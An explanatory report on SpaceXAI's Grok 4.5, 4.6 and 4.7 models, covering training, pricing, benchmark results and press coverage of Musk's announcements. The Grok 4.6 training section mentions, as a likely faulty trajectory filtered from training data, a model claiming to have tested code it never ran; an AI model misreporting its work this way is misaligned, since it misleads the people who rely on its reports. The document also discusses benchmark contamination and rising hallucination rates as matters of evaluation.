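# xAI's July 2026 announcement of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, and the models it released

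## Grok 4.5 and the company that made it

In late July 2026 Elon Musk announced two new versions of Grok, the model made by SpaceXAI, the AI division of his rocket company SpaceX. Grok 4.6, with 1.5 trillion parameters, was due around August 7, and Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion, a few weeks later. Grok 4.6 came out on August 12. Grok 4.7 followed on September 21, built on what Cursor, the coding company that helped train it, called a "new, larger base model".

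Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 succeed Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released to the public on July 8, 2026, everywhere except the European Union. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training sets. Their total is the usual measure of a model's size, so Musk was promising one successor as large as Grok 4.5 and one about 40% larger.

The division was called xAI until July 2026. Below, "xAI" refers to the division before the name change and "SpaceXAI" refers to it afterward.

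### From xAI to SpaceXAI

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share they held, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*.

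The new name followed in July. NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 to challenge enterprise coding market* dates the change to July 6, but it also describes the stock listing as still to come, so the day is less certain than the month. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* noted that Grok 4.5 was the first Grok released after the change.

Cursor is an AI assistant for programmers, launched in 2023 by a San Francisco startup whose legal name is Anysphere. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two to work together, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). SpaceX chose on June 16 to buy Cursor in an all-stock deal expected to close in the third quarter, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX*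 (2026), a notice from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis.

Cursor was still a separate company, working under the April partnership, when Grok 4.5 came out and when Grok 4.6 followed. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on August 14, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, which both cite a regulatory filing. Grok 4.7 was therefore the first of the three models released with both teams under one owner. Press reports from July disagree on Cursor's status at the release of Grok 4.5. The Information correctly called it a "soon-to-be subsidiary", while Axios' *Scoop* described the model as SpaceXAI's first release since "acquiring" the startup. Engadget's reporter thought the companies had yet to reveal their decision on the purchase,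 which SpaceX had announced three weeks earlier.

SpaceX had reasons to want Cursor. Advisor Perspectives reported that few businesses had adopted xAI's products and that the company had gone through job cuts and restructurings. The Grok app was also losing users. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) cites figures from the data firm Apptopia in which the app's average daily users fell by 28% between April and early July. Cursor brought paying programmers and a great deal of training data. In return, SpaceX could offer computing power, which it has enough of to rent to competitors. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed in May to pay about $15 billion a year for capacity, and that Google has a similar arrangement. Axios pointed out that Grok 4.5 had trained on the same pool of machines, and that SpaceXAI might at some point have to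 choose between training its own models and renting the machines out.

### How Grok 4.5 was made

Grok 4.5 began as a base model called V9-Medium. A base model is the product of the first and largest training run, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A token is about three quarters of an English word. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more likely. A finished base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

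According to AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, Musk announced on May 25 that this run was complete and that a public release would follow in mid-June. The release came about three weeks late. The name "Medium" left room for a flagship of 6 trillion parameters, which Musk planned to call Grok 5. V9-Medium was three times as large as V8, the older base model behind Grok 4.2, which was the version then in outside use. V8 had roughly 0.5 trillion parameters.

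V9 differed from V8 in more than size. According to a report on Musk's posts by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, V9 also had cleaner data and better training methods, and its engineers had adapted it to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips than the Hopper generation V8 used. Musk faulted both the quality and the coverage of V8's training data. Because these things changed along with size, this first jump is poor evidence of how much size alone improves Grok. The sizes also rest on Musk's word. *Grok 4.5*, a reference page by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, still lists the parameter count as undisclosed by SpaceXAI.

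The total of 1.5 trillion parameters also does not show how much computation the model needs for each token. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the model as a mixture of experts. In this design, many of the parameters are divided into groups called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token while the rest stay idle. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. The computation per token depends mainly on how many there are, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. Cursor did not give the number of active parameters.

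Cursor's data was added at the next stage, supplemental training, in which a finished base model gets further text training on selected data. The early test results that Musk praised in May did not yet reflect that data, Coinlive reported. In a post preserved on the aggregator site Backlist, Musk wrote, "A lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training", and said more was to come. According to Cursor's launch post, the data amounted to trillions of tokens. It records what developers using Cursor ask for and change in a body of code, and how AI agents use their tools and respond to the results. An archive of finished programs contains little of this information. Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, specialized in coding, but the two companies trained Grok 4.5 on a broader mix that included research papers, science and mathematics problems and other office work.

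An old snapshot of Cursor's source code was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data. Cursor disclosed in a footnote that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house coding test, and wrote that the size of the effect was unclear. It left the test out of the launch results and removed the snapshot from the data for later models.

Then came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of the behaviour wanted, such as a request paired with a good response. This stage turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions. Musk mentioned in his May post that SFT was under way, but neither company described it in its launch post.

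Both gave much more attention to the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries tasks, a grader rewards it for results, and training makes the kinds of step that led to reward more likely. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of automatic tests that the new code must pass; for a written report, it may be another AI model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in software engineering and other technical work that takes many steps. A single attempt could run for hours. In a simple system, the model would learn nothing until the slowest attempt finished, leaving expensive chips idle. SpaceXAI's system was asynchronous, so learning continued across tens of thousands of chips while long attempts were still running.

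Tasks of the right difficulty are scarce at this stage. If a model succeeds at every attempt, all attempts earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Cursor reports that many tasks had to be hard enough that even the best existing models failed. Engineers wrote down a problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the practice environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The agents ran on the previous model, so each generation helped build the training environments for the next.

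PYMNTS reported that employees at SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, privately tested the finished model from late June. The public launch followed on July 8.

### Tokens, prices and context

Grok 4.5 was cheap for a model near the top, though some models cost less. SpaceXAI set the price for developers who build it into their own software at $2 per million input tokens (the text they send) and $6 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). At those prices, a programmer who sends 100,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 back pays 26 cents. The same exchange costs 75 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios lists at $5 and $25. At the prices Engadget lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it costs 80 cents with the largest version, Sol, and 16 cents with the smallest, Luna.

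A customer's bill depends on both the price per token and how much the model writes, which varies between models. Models of this kind work through a problem in text before they answer, and the customer pays for that text as output. A setting called reasoning effort controls the amount of this text. Its usual levels are low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max, though few models offer them all. More effort tends to improve answers and always increases the bill, so testers print the level next to a model's name, as in "Grok 4.5 (high)" or "Opus 4.8 (max)".

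SpaceXAI advertised in its launch post that Grok 4.5 used an average of 15,954 output tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, while Opus 4.8 used 67,020, or 4.2 times as many. But Opus was running at max, the setting at which it produces the most tokens, and it solved more of the tasks, 69.2% to Grok's 64.7%. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) also found a large saving on a different and broader set of tasks, where Grok used about 14,000 output tokens per task, more than 60% below Opus 4.8, at an average cost of 31 cents.

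A context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far and any files the user has supplied. Grok 4.5's window is 500,000 tokens, or about 750 printed pages, which is half the size of the previous version's, Grok 4.3. Customers pay double once an input passes 200,000 tokens. Long windows matter most for agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools, because the window has to hold a growing record of every file opened and every command run.

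### Results at launch

Most reports of the launch repeated Grok 4.5's score of 54 on the Intelligence Index, a composite that Artificial Analysis computes from several tests it runs itself. That placed it fourth, behind the June scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60) and Opus 4.8 (56) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55). Grok 4.3 had scored 38. No earlier Grok had come so close to the leaders in that period, and Google's models now ranked below it.

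Grok 4.5's best results were on agentic tasks. On 𝜏³-Banking, in which a model plays a bank's customer-service agent and must use the bank's software correctly, it had the highest score of any model, though that was only 33%. GPT-5.5 scored 31%. On GDPval-AA, a set of realistic office assignments, other AI models choose the better of two finished pieces of work, and those choices determine each model's Elo rating. Grok 4.5 got 1543 and Opus 4.8 got 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Grok 4.5 should win about 42% of its comparisons with Opus 4.8.

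Artificial Analysis also found a weakness in Grok 4.5 using AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 25% to 54%. This rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.3 got 35 right and about 16 wrong and declined to answer most of the rest, while Grok 4.5 got 52 right and about 26 wrong. Artificial Analysis regards this as a common pattern, in which larger models answer more questions correctly but decline to answer less often.

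In a post quoted by PYMNTS, Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus had been Anthropic's top family of models until Fable 5 appeared in June, so Musk was placing Grok 4.5 just below the best models. More specifically, he called it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7, the release before Opus 4.8, in a remark quoted by The Information. Readers can check both claims against the company's own charts in one version of the launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), which gives coding test scores for both Opus models.

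| Test (percent of tasks solved) | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0, each model in its maker's own harness | 62.0 | 40.1 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, all models in one shared harness | 53 | – | 59 | 67 | 70 |
| SWE Marathon | 29.0 | 16.0 | 26.0 | – | 24.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 |

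Grok 4.5 beats Opus 4.7 on all four tests that have a figure for both. Against Opus 4.8 it wins three and loses two, and the first two rows show how much the result can depend on the set-up. A harness is the program that gives a model files and tools and carries out its commands. Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.8 by six points when each model runs in its maker's own harness, but trails by six when both use the same one. The two rows also use different editions of the test, so the harness may not explain the whole difference, but it is a fair guess that part of Grok 4.5's strength came from Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding program. Many of the rivals' figures also come from the rivals' own publications rather than a common run. Subject to those cautions, these results and the independent Index scores of 54 and 56 made "Opus-class" a reasonable description of the model at the time.

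OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely that same week. By July 17, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 57, both above Grok 4.5. Musk then announced two successors within about two weeks.

### The Intelligence Index and its versions

The Index appears in nearly every public claim about the Grok models, and it is easy to misread. It is a weighted average of test scores, each between 0 and 100 and with a fixed weight. Some tests produce Elo scores, which have no natural maximum and must be converted first. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning and tracks the Index, gives the formula for one of these tests, AA-Briefcase, as (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. Grok 4.5's latest AA-Briefcase rating of 1276 therefore becomes 0.388, or 38.8 out of 100. The test currently has a weight of 15%, so this adds 5.8 points to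 the model's Index score.

When Grok 4.5 came out, the current version was 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced on June 16 to give more weight to agentic work. GDPval-AA counted for 20% of the score, Terminal-Bench (jobs done by typing commands into a computer) for 16% and 𝜏³-Banking for 14%. The remaining 50% came from tests of knowledge, science, scientific programming and reading long documents. The weighting suited Grok 4.5, whose best results were on the three agentic tests.

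Artificial Analysis then revised the Index several times in a few months, for two reasons. Models were getting nearly everything right on some tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, either deliberately or, as with CursorBench, by accident. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore dropped a science test that had become too easy, added two harder ones, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%.

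| Version | In use from | Main change | A score on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | New set of tests | GPT-5.2: 50 (the highest) |
| 4.1 | June 16 | More weight on agentic tasks | Grok 4.5: 54 |
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | New grading models, corrected banking test | Grok 4.6: 61; Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| 4.2 | September 4 | Harder tests, more private ones | – |
| 4.3 | after September 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of 2.1 | Claude Opus 5: 51 |
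| 5.0 | by November | Nine tests in four equal categories | Grok 4.6: 31 |

Each large revision of the Artificial Analysis benchmark has lowered scores. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported in January that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0. Claude Opus 5 lost twelve points between August and version 4.3, on which Artificial Analysis put the best models at 53. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on August 12, level with OpenAI's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and now scores 31 (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6*). These drops do not imply that Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6 got worse.

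Terminal-Bench accounts for some of the lost points. Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.5 at 81.6% on edition 2.1 of that test and 10.6% on edition 4.0. At the weights used then, the old edition contributed about 13 points to the total on version 4.1, while the new one contributes about one point on version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out version 5.0, which gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Of the tests in version 4.1, only AA-Omniscience remains in much the same form.

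Grok 4.6 was in the top group in August but has since fallen below the median of 44 for models in its price class. Stronger models have joined the list since then, and the tests reward different skills. These two effects are hard to separate from the totals alone.

Version 4.1.1 moved most models by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but it raised Grok 4.5 from 54 to 56. Much of that increase probably came from the corrected banking test, where Grok 4.5's listed score is now 42.1%, up from 33% at launch. The test has a weight of 14%, so the difference is worth about 1.3 points. Grok 4.6's score of 61 was therefore a gain of five points over Grok 4.5, and comparing it with the launch score of 54 would overstate the gain as seven.

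## What Musk announced in June and July 2026

Musk at first promised one successor to Grok 4.5, a 2-trillion-parameter model due in August. On July 17 he confirmed that this model was Grok 4.6. On July 28 he instead gave that name to a retrained model the same size as Grok 4.5. The larger model, which he now put at 2.1 trillion parameters, became Grok 4.7. He announced this in short posts and replies on X, his social network.

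| Date in the US | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| June 28 | Name not yet in use; a 2-trillion model due in August | – |
| July 17 | The 2-trillion model, with initial training to finish the next week | – |
| July 24 | Due in two weeks, no size given | Due in four weeks, no size given |
| July 28 | 1.5 trillion parameters, due around August 7 | 2.1 trillion parameters, due a few weeks later |

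### One larger model, due in August

On June 28, ten days before Grok 4.5 came out, Musk wrote that a 2-trillion-parameter model would finish training in late July and be released in August. The training run used better data and a corrected recipe, which is the set of choices that govern a run, such as the mix of text and how strongly each batch of it changes the parameters. The new base model therefore differed from the previous one in more than size, as V9 had from V8.

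In another reply on X, on July 17, Musk wrote that the "2T model" would finish its initial training the next week and was better than the 1.5-trillion model "in every way". Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop whose blog follows Musk's posts closely, calculated in *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) that the new model was 33% larger than Grok 4.5 and thought it might be available as soon as August.

In the same reply, Musk said he expected the larger model to come close to Grok 4.5 in both speed and token efficiency, which is how few tokens a model needs for a given task, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家 ("IT Home"). He was certain that the new model would beat Grok 4.5, but said only that it "might be able to exceed Kimi", meaning Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had just overtaken Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index.

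Musk then confirmed the name Grok 4.6 in a reply to an X user, Andrew Curran. Basenor's *Grok 4.6 Confirmed* (2026) dates the reply to 02:22 UTC on July 18. That was 10:22 p.m. on July 17 in New York and 10:22 a.m. on July 18 in Beijing, which is why American and Asian accounts give different dates for it.

The reply gave no release date. Musk had said in March that xAI updated its models twice a week, so the blog Basenor estimated that Grok 4.6 might be only days away. This was a poor guess, because frequent small updates to a model already in service are weak evidence of how soon a new base model will be ready, and Musk had just written that this one was still in its first stage of training.

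### From one release to two

The name Grok 4.7 appeared a week later, on July 24, when Musk said that Grok 4.6 would come out in two weeks and Grok 4.7 in four, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克称：Grok4.6将于两周后推出 Grok4.7将于四周后推出* (2026), a one-sentence news flash on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney. The flash is from 2:41 a.m. on July 25 in Beijing, when it was still July 24 in the United States. It gives no parameter counts.

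This statement is probably the origin of a report that matches neither the earlier plan nor the later one. Daily News' *Elon Musk Announces Upcoming Release of 2T Parameter Grok 4.6 Model*, an item in an automated news digest, said the 2-trillion-parameter model would be released as Grok 4.6 by August 7, followed by Grok 4.7 by August 21. Those dates are exactly two and four weeks after July 24, and the digest seems to have combined them with the size Musk had given a week earlier. It correctly described Grok 4.7's specifications as undisclosed at that point.

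*Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) quotes a July 28 post in which Musk gave the sizes of both models. He wrote that Grok 4.6 "releases around August 7" and "will be the 1.5T model with significantly improved SFT & RL", the last two stages of training. Grok 4.7 "will be the 2.1T model released a few weeks later". Musk called it "better than 4.6 in every way, except slightly slower to serve", and said it would have "even better token efficiency".

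Judging by reports of his posts, this was the first time Musk called the larger model slower. This is consistent with his July 17 post, since a model can be slightly slower than Grok 4.5 and still close to it in speed. But he now named speed as an explicit exception to "in every way". His forecast for token efficiency, by contrast, improved from close to Grok 4.5's to better than Grok 4.6's.

A model that is slower to serve, or run for users, writes fewer tokens per second, but it may finish a task just as soon if it also needs fewer tokens. For example, a model that writes 80 tokens per second takes 175 seconds to do a task that needs 14,000 tokens. A model that writes 72 tokens per second takes the same time if it needs only 12,600. Musk gave no figures for the change in serving speed or token use, so it was unclear from his post whether Grok 4.7 would feel slower to use.

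Musk also did not explain the new numbering in that post, or mention that Grok 4.6 had been the name of the larger model eleven days earlier. The 2.1-trillion Grok 4.7 was nevertheless very likely the same model as the 2-trillion Grok 4.6. The June plan had allowed about four weeks just to finish the 2-trillion run, so SpaceXAI would hardly have had time to train another model of that size in between. Musk also praised both in the same words. The simplest explanation for the extra 0.1 trillion is that he had rounded the earlier figure.

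The new Grok 4.6 was the real addition to the plan. It had as many parameters as Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI could improve the later stages of training without waiting for the larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) fits this reading. It describes the model as building on Grok 4.5, with a longer run of supplemental training before new rounds of SFT and RL. Musk's post had mentioned only the SFT and RL.

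Musk gave no reason for splitting one release into two, but the schedule may explain it. Grok 4.5 came out 44 days after he announced that its base model was complete. If the larger base model was finished around July 24 and needed as long, it would have been ready in early September. An August release had therefore been optimistic from the start, and a retrained 1.5-trillion model gave SpaceXAI something to release that month while work on the larger one continued.

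By the same arithmetic, Musk may already have had the smaller model in mind for Grok 4.6 on July 24, because two weeks would have been very little time to turn a just-finished base model into a product. The dates also fit the July 28 plan well. But Musk's deadlines are often ambitious, and on July 24 he may still have been thinking of the 2-trillion model as Grok 4.6 and a later version as Grok 4.7.

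This matters for checking Musk's forecasts, because a claim about "Grok 4.6" from before July 28 may not be about the model released under that name. His remark about Kimi was about the 2-trillion-parameter model, so it should count as a forecast for Grok 4.7. Basenor's *Grok 4.5, 4.6, and Tavily* (2026) records that on July 23 Musk wrote "Grok 4.6 will do much better" in a thread with ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI models on abstract reasoning puzzles. He could have meant either model. On July 30, when he called Grok 4.6 a significant improvement, he must have meant the 1.5-trillion-parameter model.

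The renumbering also hid a delay. Anyone following only the name would have seen Grok 4.6 still due in August. But in June Musk had promised the larger model for August, and it was now due "a few weeks" after August 7, which could easily mean September.

### How the press read the July 28 post

Chinese financial media picked up the post within hours. 东方财富网's *马斯克表示 Grok 4.6预计在8月7日发布* (2026), another one-sentence flash on Eastmoney, appeared at 23:21 in Beijing, or 11:21 that morning in New York. It gives the expected date as August 7, without Musk's "around". 每经网's *马斯克称Grok 4.6将于8月7日前后发布* (2026), a slightly longer item published the following evening on the website of China's National Business Daily, keeps the qualification and reports both sizes.

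Hardly anyone pointed out that the plan had changed. IT Home (IT之家) reported on July 18 that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters. Its July 30 article, *马斯克：Grok 4.6将于8月7日发布，几周后推出2.1万亿参数Grok 4.7* (2026), gave the figure as 1.5 trillion and did not mention the earlier report. Basenor likewise added the July 28 post to its July 23 article without noting the change. Its copy of the post was also cut off, so its summary includes the slower speed but not the better token efficiency.

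Mullick, writing for The American Bazaar about three hours after the first Chinese news flash, was more careful than most coverage. The article calls the timeline tentative and notes that Musk had given no specific date for Grok 4.7. It also warns that more parameters do not automatically make a model better at every task, since its design and training matter too.

Other coverage added claims that Musk had not made. *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, an article on the United Arab Emirates technology site tbreak, described 1.5 trillion parameters as "a substantial step up from Grok 4.5" and said the base model was bigger, but Grok 4.5 already had 1.5 trillion. The mistake changes the meaning of the announcement, because Musk was promising that Grok 4.6 would improve through better training at the same size. The article also summed up the company's strategy as letting "raw scale do the talking", which at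 most describes Grok 4.7.

tbreak also expanded Musk's "RL" into reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and their preferences determine what training rewards. Musk had written only "RL", which covers many other kinds of reward. Much of the RL behind Grok 4.5 had used tasks whose results a program could check, so there was little reason to assume that he meant human feedback in particular.

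The article also says Musk called Grok 4.7 "better than our 1.5T in every way". In the July 28 post he compared it with "4.6". The comparison with the 1.5-trillion model matches what he wrote about the 2-trillion model on July 17. tbreak apparently treated the two as the same model, which was probably right, but did not tell readers that the number had changed.

All these reports took their parameter counts from Musk, and no outside source had confirmed them. Mullick observed that the company had published no independently verified benchmarks for either model. In September, *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, still cited Musk's earlier disclosure for the 2.1 trillion figure. How Musk rounds also affects the comparison with Grok 4.5, since his change from 2 to 2.1 trillion raises the larger model's size advantage from 33% to 40%.

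tbreak took "a few weeks" to mean that Grok 4.7 would come out in late August or early September. It also joked that August 7 "in Musk time" might mean August 14. On August 4, during SpaceX's first earnings call, Musk said that Grok 4.6 would come out the following week, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练*, a news flash from the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). That meant a release on August 10 or later.

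## Grok 4.6 as released on August 12, 2026

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, five weeks after Grok 4.5 and five days after the date Musk had given in July. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5 in the company's "1.5T-scale model family". The company thus backed Musk's figure of 1.5 trillion parameters, if only as a round number. *Anthropic’s Watermarks, Grok 4.6 Surges, Qwen’s Open Weights*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, noted that the company did not disclose the architecture or the number of active parameters.

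### How SpaceXAI trained it

SpaceXAI described the training in three short paragraphs of its launch post. *SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 and Grok @Bot* (2026), an AI news digest from Latent Space, reprinted them in full and described them as the only disclosure, though the model card adds a few details. SpaceXAI changed all three stages that follow a base model: supplemental training, SFT and RL. It did not say whether the new supplemental run restarted from the base model or continued from Grok 4.5.

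That run was longer than Grok 4.5's. It mainly used high-quality engineering material and text, written by AI models and filtered by SpaceXAI, about reasoning and advanced technical concepts. Published writing often skips the intermediate steps of a hard argument because its readers can fill them in. A model can write out those steps in quantity, which gives the next model more to learn from. The run also included anonymized records of work done in Cursor. According to The Batch, some of that work was done with models other than Grok.

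SpaceXAI also credits an improved optimizer, the procedure that sets how far and in which direction each parameter moves after each batch of text. With a better optimizer, a model learns more from the same text and computing time. SpaceXAI did not name the optimizer it used.

SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 regenerate the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example is a trajectory, the full record of a model working through a task. The examples covered different reasoning effort levels and harnesses, and subjects from science to office work.

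Using one model to write the next one's examples has practical advantages. A person would need days to write out a long programming session step by step, and the result would not look much like how a model works. An existing model can produce many such records. It can also do the same task at both low and high effort, so that its successor learns what each setting means. Grok 4.5 was also probably better at writing these examples than whichever model wrote the earlier ones.

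The new model may also learn Grok 4.5's mistakes, so SpaceXAI had AI models read the trajectories and reject faulty ones. It did not list the faults, but a likely example is a trajectory that ends with the model claiming to have tested code it never ran. Filtering can also raise the quality of the training data above Grok 4.5's average, because only the better attempts remain, but it cannot add solutions that Grok 4.5 never found.

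In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces whatever succeeds. SpaceXAI used RL to train Grok 4.6 on office work and general coding, and built special environments for web development, computer-aided design (CAD) and kernel optimization. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. Kernels suit RL well because a computer can check whether their output is correct and measure how fast they run. CAD has a similar advantage, since software can build a part from the model's instructions and compare its shape with the one requested. Not all the rewards were automatic, since SpaceXAI mentions both "human and synthetic reward signals", so tbreak's guess that RL meant human feedback was partly right.

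SpaceXAI tested this skill by asking an earlier checkpoint of Grok, a version saved partway through training, to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven. Three went into service, and together they let the system read 3.1% more input and write 1.5% more output in the same time.

### Benchmark results

In its launch post, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but left out Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than any of them on the Intelligence Index. The model card includes Opus 5 for most of the same tests. Both Grok models ran at high effort, and the others ran at max effort unless marked otherwise.

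| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 56 | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1753 | 1526 | 1728 | 1741 | 1849 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1577 | 1313 | 1502 | 1574 | 1715 |
| APEX-Agents (%) | 57.5 | 47.1 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Harvey LAB (%) | 15.8 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (%) | 65.9 | 54.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
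| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (%) | 26.0 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 43.5 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | 61.3 | 56.6 | 60.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| APEX-SWE (%) | 56.4 | 53.6 | 45.8 (xhigh) | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| CursorBench 3.2 (%) | 69.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 70.5 | – |

Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 in every row. It beat Fable 5 on three of the nine individual tests, all three involving office or legal work. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) gives the same count. Against Opus 5, it led only on Harvey LAB. The launch post gives Fable 5 a lower FrontierCode score, 63.6%, which is the card's figure for Opus 5, so SpaceXAI may have copied the wrong number.

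Two of Grok 4.6's three wins over Fable 5 are too narrow to show which model is better on those tests. On GDPval-AA v2, which tests office assignments, Grok 4.6 leads by 12 points, so it should win about 52 of 100 comparisons with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis estimates each rating from a limited number of comparisons, so it also calculates a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the rating that unlimited comparisons would give.

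Grok 4.6's rating of 1753 was 12 points above Fable 5's 1741, but their margins of error overlap. Either model could be ahead, though the overlap doesn't prove they are equal. Artificial Analysis considers Grok 4.6 statistically indistinguishable from both Fable 5 and Qwen3.8 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Later in August, The Batch gave Grok 4.6's rating as 1746, a drop of 7 points, or more than half its lead over Fable 5.

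The assignments in AA-Briefcase are longer. They would take a person weeks and require an agent to work through thousands of files. Grok 4.6 led Fable 5 by only three points on this benchmark. Its improvement over Grok 4.5 is much clearer. The 227-point difference on GDPval-AA implies that Grok 4.6 would win about 79% of comparisons with Grok 4.5.

Harvey LAB, from the legal software company Harvey, gives an agent a client's files and asks for finished legal work. A task counts only if the work meets every criterion, so scores are low. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that the best model on the current edition meets 96% of the individual criteria but completes only 27% of the tasks. The private set has 120 tasks, so Grok 4.6's score of 15.8% in August represents 19 tasks and Fable 5's 11.3% represents 13 or 14, a lead of only five or six tasks. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that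 no model could have met, so some of the August tasks were impossible to complete.

On APEX-Agents, which simulates work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, Grok 4.6 scored close behind the leaders. Its ten-point gain over Grok 4.5 is harder to interpret because the published scores for Grok 4.5 differ. *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*, from Mercor, which runs the test, had reported only 34.2%, while SpaceXAI's table lists 47.1%. A change in the test or its set-up seems the most likely reason for the difference.

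Grok 4.6 trailed most clearly in programming. DeepSWE requires a model to complete long software projects, and Grok 4.6 solved 65.9%, up from 54% for Grok 4.5 but seven points behind Sol. It completed 26% of the 74 difficult tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, well behind Sol and further behind Opus 5. Part of its gain over Grok 4.5 may come from the harness, since Terminal-Bench's developers recorded 17.8% for Grok 4.5 in Cursor's program, two points more than in Grok Build.

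Grok 4.6 had looked much closer to the best models on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 88.4%, less than a point behind Opus 5. The Intelligence Index still used that edition in August, with a weight of 16%. Replacing it with edition 3.0 at the same weight would have widened the gap between Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 on the index by about 2.7 points.

APEX-SWE tests models on connecting software systems and diagnosing failures from monitoring data. Grok 4.6 scored 2.8 points higher than Grok 4.5, but Mercor had given Grok 4.5's score a margin of error of 6 points either way at launch, so the gain could be due to chance. CursorBench results also call for caution, because Cursor runs the test and helped train the model. Cursor had removed its leaked source code from the training data for later models, but Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, whose training data included that code.

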